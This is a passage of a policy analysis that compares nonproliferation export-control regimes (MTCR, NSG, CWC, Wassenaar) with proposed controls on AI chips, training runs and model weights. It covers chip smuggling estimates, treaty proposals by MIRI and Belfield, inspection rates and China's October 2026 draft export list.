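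Analysts disagree about what happened in some cases. Spector associates nine successes with the regime, including China's decision in 1992 not to send Pakistan its M-11 missiles. Karp, in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, writes that China supplied them in 1992 and 1993. China promised to halt missile exports in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, and Chinese firms kept selling missile technology after each promise.

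Karp still thinks the regime achieved a lot. In the late 1980s roughly a dozen countries were considering intercontinental missiles, and by 2012 he counted four candidates, though he gives part of the credit to the end of the Cold War and the decline of wars between states. Mistry (2003), in *Beyond the MTCR*, is more sceptical, arguing that the regime may temporarily weaken a state's determination to build missiles but cannot prevent their eventual development. Karp also accepts that the regime cannot stop a country with no interest in joining international society, so the two differ mainly over the value of delay. Karp thinks slowing the surviving programmes gave neighbouring countries time to adjust.

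Some of the best evidence of delay comes from officials in the missile programmes that the controls were meant to slow. The commission's working paper draws on conversations with officials in Chinese, Indian, Russian and Ukrainian programmes, who said that controls had delayed or blocked many technologies or made them more expensive. One official at a Chinese rocket institute complained that "our lab does not get the US technology we want". Officials may complain in the hope of looser controls, but they also like to boast of self-reliance, so the admission is probably still useful evidence.

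Sidhu argues the opposite, that the controls revived programmes that were losing support at home. India, for example, justified developing its own components partly as protection against embargoes. He also notes that Israel, India and Pakistan all tested missiles within about two years of the regime's announcement. The timing is weak evidence, because a missile tested in 1988 had usually been in development for years.

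Iran has since become a supplier itself and has passed missile technology to the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025) includes a case study of the Houthis.

### The Khan network

In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He went home with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the suppliers, and Pakistan began buying parts in Europe. In 1978 its agents bought frequency changers from a British company without needing an export licence, because Britain's control list did not yet cover them. After Britain tightened its controls, agents in Canada bought ordinary electronic parts so that Pakistani engineers could build the devices themselves, which a control on finished devices alone does little to prevent.

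Khan and his associates later sold the technology on. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces it from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. For the Libyan order, the network had parts made at a factory in Malaysia, which was outside the NSG and did not pass its Strategic Trade Act until 2010, so no licensing officer would have seen them. In October 2003 American and British intelligence tracked a ship carrying these parts, the *BBC China*, and had it diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, and the network soon collapsed.

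### Kemp's case against relying on controls

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks suppliers lost control of centrifuges long ago. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he studied 21 centrifuge programmes, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries and examined what the machines require. More than a dozen countries had developed centrifuges independently. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014), which also draws on formerly secret American and British government studies, concludes that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Kemp says the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing caught up.

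A rough calculation shows why a centrifuge builder can manage without listed materials. The NSG's dual-use list covers aluminium alloy tubes wider than 75 mm if the alloy's strength reaches 460 megapascals. A tube just below that strength, with a density of 2,800 kg per cubic metre, bursts at a wall speed of about 405 metres per second. A maraging steel tube at its own control threshold reaches 494. Separative work rises with the square of wall speed, so the aluminium machine does about two-thirds as much if both run equally close to their limits. The builder would need about 50% more machines, which is expensive but not prohibitive.

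One reply is that the countries that worried suppliers most did not take this route. Pakistan, Libya, Iran and North Korea all used technology that came from the Netherlands through Khan. Even if they bought it only because it was for sale, they must have expected it to save time or reduce the risk of failure. The purchases also left traces that intelligence agencies could follow, whereas a home-grown programme, Kemp stresses, is extremely hard to detect.

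Another reply is that controls may do most against a weak state that cannot run a research programme and has to buy everything. Kemp names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own institutions, and accepts that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse. But he would rather work on the reasons governments want the bomb, such as insecurity and prestige. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, calls Kemp's article well researched and reads it as a case for rebalancing policy, which would leave some role for controls.

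In a 2009 statistical study, Matthew Kroenig reported that states that received sensitive nuclear help, such as assistance with enrichment, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. The same year, Matthew Fuhrmann linked even ordinary civilian agreements to a higher risk of a weapons programme. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* disputes the second link. He argues that civilian programmes make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more painful, which offsets the technical benefit. All of these studies are limited because only about ten countries have ever built a bomb and suppliers did not pick their customers at random. They also measure the effect of supplying a country, which differs somewhat from the effect of a control list because a refused buyer may go elsewhere.

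### How many AI chips got through

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for CNAS (2025) that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They multiplied a plausible number of black-market sellers by a plausible volume for each. Their ranges, as Epoch AI later reused them, were 38 to 150 sellers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller a year. The geometric means of these ranges, roughly 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist call their estimate an extrapolation from known cases. At their median, smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year.

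Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added a second method, which starts with a database of alleged diversions and adjusts for possible false allegations and undetected smuggling. The results are in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers counts as two. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but warns that the unit ignores memory and software. The table gives medians, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets, and includes a projection by the ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria that Epoch AI used for comparison.

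| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

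The estimates agree fairly well but are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled the resale market largely as CNAS had. The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's median guess is 25 per cent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, and its range runs from 10 to 80 per cent. The same cases imply eight times as much smuggling at 10 per cent as at 80 per cent.

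If each run takes 90 days and the chips operate at 40 per cent of peak speed, as assumed earlier, 660,000 H100s could carry out about 20 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Epoch AI estimates that this many chips would be roughly a third of China's total computing power but about 3 per cent of the world's. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Customs data suggest the same. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as how each records goods in transit, but a $3.2 billion gap is large.

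### The smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026

The largest criminal case began on 19 March 2026 with the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer, and two colleagues. Prosecutors allege they diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through intermediaries in Taiwan and South-East Asia. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that they allegedly forged documents and used dummy equipment to fool auditors. The indictment specifically says that $510 million worth of servers reached China in the spring of 2025, so Epoch AI models the total as anywhere between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. A few days later, the FBI's investigation of a second scheme led to the arrest of three people who allegedly ordered 750 servers, worth about $170 million, under false certificates.

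The figures for Megaspeed, whose boxes Nvidia had struggled to inspect, are less certain. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's database therefore includes about 50,000 missing chips, though nobody has proved that they went to China. Enforcement was also slow. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and sent agents to Singapore that June, the month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

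Tighter rules can increase smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that the total smuggled into China rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the H20 ban in April 2025 closed a large legal channel. Before then, Chinese buyers had legally imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s. The controls still cost them money, since smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

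### How far behind China is

The controls seem to have hurt Chinese chip makers more than Chinese model makers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But in November 2026 a group of US senators cited estimates that China's best models trailed America's by only six to nine months.

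Since 2022 the United States has received about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 per cent, including chips made in China. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed earlier, this sevenfold gap would correspond to a lag of about 22 months, but the real lag seems much shorter. Chinese developers may concentrate their chips on fewer training runs, learn from published American research or rent computing power abroad. The national totals also include chips used to run models for customers, so they overstate the gap in training.

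Some of China's chip shortage would exist without export controls. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they could not have matched American spending on chips even in an open market. But they might earn more if they had more chips to serve customers. Nobody can observe how the Chinese industry would have developed without the controls, and China's own restrictions on importing the H20 and H200 make the comparison harder. Historians of the Condor II missile face the same difficulty, because the missile regime, Iraq's unpaid bills and American pressure all came within about three years.

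The value of a delay also depends on the aim of the controls. Six to nine months is close to failure if the aim is to keep a country from ever gaining a capability, but it may be enough to preserve a lead if the controls keep renewing the delay. The missile regime's members mostly wanted to prevent capabilities altogether and often only delayed them, whereas BIS has said that its chip rules serve American leadership in AI.

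### Few suppliers, narrow chokepoints and shared intelligence

Controls worked best where a buyer depended on a few suppliers for something it could not make itself. The Condor II missile relied on about 20 firms for custom engineering, so losing one contractor could stall the work for months. AI chips, by contrast, are standard products. Nvidia designs most of the restricted ones, but they pass through server makers, cloud companies and distributors, and a buyer refused by one can try another. In 2024 Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors offering banned chips in China. Supply is much more concentrated one step earlier, where ASML dominates advanced lithography and three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

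Chokepoints lasted as long as the technology stayed hard to make. Centrifuges stopped being a chokepoint because the 1960s design remained good enough for a bomb while factories everywhere improved. Chip-making has been different so far because Huawei has to compete with each new Nvidia generation, and the estimate that Huawei's share will shrink suggests that the memory chokepoint is holding. This protects a lead, but it offers less protection against a particular dangerous ability, because the computing power needed to reach that ability keeps falling until older or domestically made chips are enough.

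Shared intelligence did more against the Khan network than the lists did, but regime members have not been good at sharing it routinely. Congressional auditors found in 2002 that 65 per cent of MTCR members were not reporting refusals on time. For AI chips, much of the useful information is already public. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise openly. Epoch AI found the mismatch in Malaysian trade from customs records, though not until September 2026. If officials in Kuala Lumpur and Washington had compared shipments every month, they could have seen it much earlier, while some of the servers were still in Malaysia.

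## Which structure suits which part of AI

Comparing customs data every month would catch more smuggled servers, but it would not cover chips that never leave the country where they were made. A scheme for AI has to deal with both. The table compares the four structures on five tests.

| Test | CWC schedules | MTCR categories | NSG lists | Wassenaar annexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach over activity inside a state | Limits, declarations and foreign inspectors | None | Only in the buyer's country, through safeguards | None |
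| Tolerance of mass commercial use | High in Schedule 3, almost none in Schedule 1 | Low in Category I, higher in Category II | Low for the trigger list, high for the dual-use list | High |
| Sensitivity to quantity | Annual weight decides the duty | Almost none | Exemptions for small amounts | Members report totals, with no threshold |
| Speed of change | About 20 months for the Novichok agents, with a vote if talks fail | Consensus; main threshold the same since 1987 | Consensus, often after a shock such as India's test | Yearly, by consensus; Russia can block |
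| Acceptability to states outside the supplier group | High: 193 members under common rules | Low: outsiders may follow the rules but have no say | Mixed: civilian trade in return for inspections | Moderate: it targets no state, but outsiders have no say |

The CWC does best on most of these tests, but only because its members let foreign inspectors into their factories. Wassenaar members have the lightest obligations, and the regime collects the least information about their customers. The MTCR applies its controls regardless of quantity, which suits missiles because a single one can carry a nuclear bomb. This works poorly for chips because a handful of them can do little harm.

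### Chip factories and lithography machines

The missile regime's ban on exporting factories is a poor model for chip-making, despite the apparent similarity. Its members do not export complete factories to anyone, even allies. The chip industry could not survive such a rule, because ASML builds its lithography machines in the Netherlands and the companies that need the best ones are mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

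The NSG's criteria for enrichment plants fit chip-making better. A supplier may sell only to a buyer that meets every condition. The buyer's government might have to apply the same export controls as the seller's, report how many AI chips its factories make each year, and forbid anyone to copy or resell the chip-making machines. The machines' manufacturer could keep control of spare parts and repairs, much as nuclear suppliers provide enrichment equipment in a form the buyer cannot copy.

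Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, propose a stricter rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Members could sell one another chips with a presumption of approval, but every sale of chip-making equipment would need the consent of an executive council. The rule is stricter for equipment because chips are useful for only a few years, while a country could join the agreement, build factories, withdraw and go on making chips.

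The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and act by consensus, so Beijing could block the shipment of a Dutch machine to Taiwan and Washington could block one to Shanghai. Neither government is likely to accept the other's veto soon. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

A flat ban still leaves less room for bargaining than criteria do. India negotiated an exception from the NSG's conditions in 2008, whereas the ban on exporting missile factories survived two American efforts to loosen the rules around it. Suppliers could keep some of this advantage by banning sales to any country that rejects the criteria.

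### Leading chips and older chips

The conditions attached to the NSG's trigger list also suit the fastest AI chips, because the buyers of most concern order thousands at a time and install them at a fixed site. A supplier could ask these buyers for government assurances, security measures and inspections without asking the same of a university that wants eight chips.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, worked out a scheme of this kind. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that sets safety standards and checks whether countries meet them. Under a linked "Secure Chips Agreement", suppliers would export large quantities of leading chips only to countries that passed. He would build it in four stages:

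1. Every leading chip gets a unique number, and producers and sellers report each transfer to a register.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for its chips under a chain of custody, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features, such as location checks or limits on linking chips together.
4. Suppliers withhold chips from countries that stay outside the agency.

Belfield thinks reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start the register. He points out that each item on the NSG's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. So, at least until Chinese factories catch up, a small group of suppliers can do for chips what the NSG needs 48 governments to do for nuclear goods.

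The short life of chips also gives exporters leverage. A reactor runs for decades, so a buyer that breaks its promises still has the reactor. A company that wants to compete with the best AI developers needs each new generation of chips, which gives it a reason to keep its promises. This leverage is weaker against a buyer that wants only one dangerous ability and can wait for better algorithms.

The main alternative is the missile regime's strong presumption of denial, which needs no inspectors. It suits sales to a declared rival, where no assurance would satisfy the seller. But most leading chips go to ordinary businesses in friendly countries, and refusing all of those sales would lead the customers to buy from Huawei instead.

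Older chips have more in common with bulk chemicals such as phosgene, because they are widespread and dangerous only in large numbers. A rule modelled on Schedule 3 would ignore a chip's age and count the total TPP at each site. If governments used the 12 million TPP in BIS's November 2026 rule as the threshold, an operator would have to declare a data centre once it had 759 H100s or 2,404 of the older A100s.

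Wassenaar's Dual-Use List is an easier way to control older chips, since it needs no treaty or inspections and exporters already know how to apply it. But a licence covers a chip only when it crosses a border. Once a country has hundreds of thousands of old chips, their owners can sell them to one another within its borders, and only a duty to declare large sites would reveal where they end up.

### Training runs and clusters

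The CWC is the only one of the four structures that covers a company training a model in its own country. Governments could require developers to declare training runs above one threshold and accept inspection above a higher one, as they do for thiodiglycol. California and the European Union already have part of this structure because they impose duties on developers above a threshold, but no foreign inspectors check compliance.

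Scher and colleagues want such checks, and they cite the 1998 law that bound US companies to the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that a government can bring its own industry under a treaty. The table shows their limits on training and the number of H100s that would reach each limit in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft | H100s | Nearest CWC rule |
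|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 325 | Near-total ban on Schedule 1 chemicals |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned | More than 33 | The same |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must approve on site | 3 to 325 | Declaration and inspection for Schedule 2 |
| Below 10²² FLOP | None | Fewer than 3 | Amounts below the declaration threshold |

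The upper limit is a hundredth of California's and a tenth of the EU's. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than that, including China's DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Other treaty drafts also generally set lower limits than existing laws, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). An early draft, in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from both the CWC and the nuclear treaty and would have had members meet at least once a year to review the limit.

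The MIRI draft would also put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about 253,000 TPP, one-47th of BIS's threshold) in a declared site. Governments would submit a register of these chips within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at half of peak speed, would need 7.3 days to reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster of that size could easily pass the lower limit but not the upper one.

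Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily locate a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. The limit of 16 is therefore far below the size they are confident authorities could find.

It would also go out of date. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed earlier, one H100 could do in about two and a half years what 16 do today. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Without the restriction, though, a fixed training limit would hold for only a few years, because enforcing it would eventually require inspectors to monitor home computers.

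The draft allows faster urgent changes than the CWC does. The head of its technical body could alter a threshold immediately, and the change would stand for 30 days unless the council approved it for longer. Algorithms would improve by only about 9 per cent in that time. But either the United States or China could then let the change lapse, so it would last beyond 30 days only if both agreed to keep it.

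### How often inspectors would need to visit

The CWC's inspection rates would be far too low for monitoring training runs. Suppose a country declared 400 data centres under the cap for Schedule 3 sites, which is at most 20 inspections a year. If inspectors chose sites at random, a given data centre would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of a visit during a 90-day run. If they spread the same visits over the 20 largest sites, the chance would be about 25 per cent for each of those sites.

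Large training sites would therefore need either rules like those for Schedule 1, which has no such cap, or cameras and seals like those the IAEA leaves in nuclear plants. Scher and colleagues call for continuous checks at every declared cluster. Inspectors could measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work to check that the results match. They could also limit the speed of links between chips, since training currently needs much faster links than answering users' questions does. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

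*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) gives good reasons to insist on inspections. It examines five security arrangements, which cover nuclear safeguards, American and Russian nuclear arsenals, chemical weapons, biological weapons and the Wassenaar export controls. The biological weapons treaty has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it for nearly two decades with a secret programme that employed more than 50,000 people. Western governments learned the programme's scale only when senior scientists defected.

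Inspections did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. The other members suspended some of its rights in 2021, but Russia protected it in the UN Security Council. An AI treaty would face the same problem with any country that a great power wanted to protect.

The MIRI draft has weaker challenge inspections than the CWC. CWC members can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Under the MIRI draft, such an inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues rely on both countries' intelligence services to compensate.

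An end-use control such as BIS's November rule is the strongest alternative to a treaty, mainly because it already exists. It covers clusters in most of the world and does not need China's consent. But it does not cover training runs by American companies at home or by Chinese companies on Chinese chips, which matter most if the worry is the most capable models.

The border is a better dividing line between supplier lists and domestic duties than the distinction between hardware and training runs. A supplier list can govern a chip until it arrives, and a duty to declare it and accept inspection can govern it once it is in use, including in the country that made it. Assigning supplier lists to hardware and domestic duties to training runs is only partly right, because an inspector can't verify a training run without knowing where the chips are. Most of the checks in the MIRI draft are on chips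 rather than models.

### Model weights

None of the four structures fits model weights well, because making a thousand copies takes hardly more effort than making one. The closest match is again the NSG's black-box rule. A developer that offers its model over the internet supplies it in black-box form, because customers get the model's answers but never its weights. Customers may still use those answers to train another model, so some of the original's abilities can get out.

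A second approach would impose security duties on developers at home, much as the CWC confines most Schedule 1 production to a single small facility in each country. Belfield cites RAND's scale of five security levels, and wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies may have improved since then. Export licensing does not prevent theft, so an export control on weights adds little until developers can protect them.

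Neither approach applies to published weights, which export lists generally exempt. A domestic rule against publishing weights would be a different and much more contested kind of law.

### China's draft list of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to their catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The other 17 are in solar power and biomedicine, and of the 40, 14 would go in the prohibited tier and 26 in the restricted tier, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described the change as routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

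The prohibited tier covers the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents used in critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. The restricted tier includes the design of AI chips that pack several components closely together or stack them. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at a Chinese industry portal, told Global Times that "core" large models are prohibited and "important" ones restricted.

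These tiers depend on a model's data and customers, whereas the American control on weights depended on training compute. A small model trained on secret data from China's power grid could fall in the top Chinese tier, even though it would have been far below the American limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. A much larger model trained on public web pages might fall outside the Chinese prohibition. China proposed its controls on finished models about a month before BIS formally removed the American ones, so China may soon have such controls while the United States has none.

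The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already published in papers or as open source is exempt, while new open-source exports and Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad would get simplified licensing. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, for example of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Public comments closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement.

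China's list could also limit the spread of Chinese models that anyone can download. AsiaOne reports that by July officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Trivium China, a consultancy, noted in a podcast that Beijing was trying to limit the spread of these models abroad while Washington was trying to limit their spread in the United States.

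When two supplier countries keep separate control lists, one sale may need permission from both. For example, a company in Singapore that wants to install a Chinese model on American chips for a customer in Indonesia might need approval from both China and the United States, and either could stop the sale. Each government would also suspect the other of using its list to win customers.

Smaller countries that used to copy a common list would have to choose between two. At a SIPRI workshop in Canberra in September, participants discussed how rivals' use of export controls against each other affects the functioning and legitimacy of the multilateral regimes (SIPRI 2026).

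A second list would help in one way, because China would have officials who license AI exports and could discuss the details with their American counterparts. Both systems already exclude published models and most access over the internet. The two governments also set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, with a channel for reporting incidents. They could use it to tell each other about refused sales, as Wassenaar members do, which would be much easier than agreeing on a common list.

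### The countries left outside

Countries that do not make AI chips can fairly complain that a supplier group decides who may have them while its members keep the best for themselves. The five countries that BIS singled out as diversion risks in November 2026 had no vote on the licence requirements it imposed. Belfield expects critics to say of his scheme, as they do of the nuclear treaty, that it divides the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not. He names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as buyers that might resent it.

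His main reply is that any state could buy chips if it adopted the safety rules and passed the checks, and a state that failed could try again later. Even China would have a way to earn looser controls, which it lacks today. This answers much of the complaint, provided the conditions are really about safety and someone other than the seller judges whether a country meets them. The investment condition in the American draft rule of March 2026 would not have met these requirements.

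Another reply is to share the benefits. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW trains specialists and supports peaceful chemistry, and that the IAEA promotes civilian nuclear energy, which gives states without weapons a reason to join and stay. A French national commission proposed a similar "1% AI" mechanism to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries.

Sharing chips carries a risk that sharing fertiliser research does not. If suppliers set aside 1 per cent of 10 million H100s for poorer countries, a single government that gathered all 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Belfield's idea of chips with limited links to other chips would help, since a country could use them to run models but would struggle to combine them for a large training run. Access to finished models over the internet would be safer still, but recipients would depend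 on the company that runs them.

The third reply is to add a treaty to the supplier list. The Zangger Committee and the Australia Group already work alongside treaties. Countries outside the supplier group would then get a say in the rules and inspections, while suppliers would keep a list they can change among themselves. This would take a long time. Belfield notes that the IAEA agreed its inspection model only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after it was founded.

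The proposals disagree about whether China must join from the start. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one including China, because of hostility between China and the United States, Chinese anger over the chip controls and Western fear of espionage. Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because they estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

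Both can be right about different parts of AI. While Huawei's output stays small, allied suppliers can control most of the world's leading chips without China. They cannot limit training runs that way, because much of the training happens in China, and American companies would not accept a limit that their Chinese competitors ignored.

A rival that joins an agreement can later leave it. Wasil and colleagues note that two-party agreements avoid the gridlock of larger groups but can collapse when relations between the parties break down. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear arms treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Scher and colleagues would let the council cap annual chip production, so that no member could build up a large stock of chips before leaving. The cap would work only if the United States and China let inspectors follow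 new chips from the factory to the data centre.
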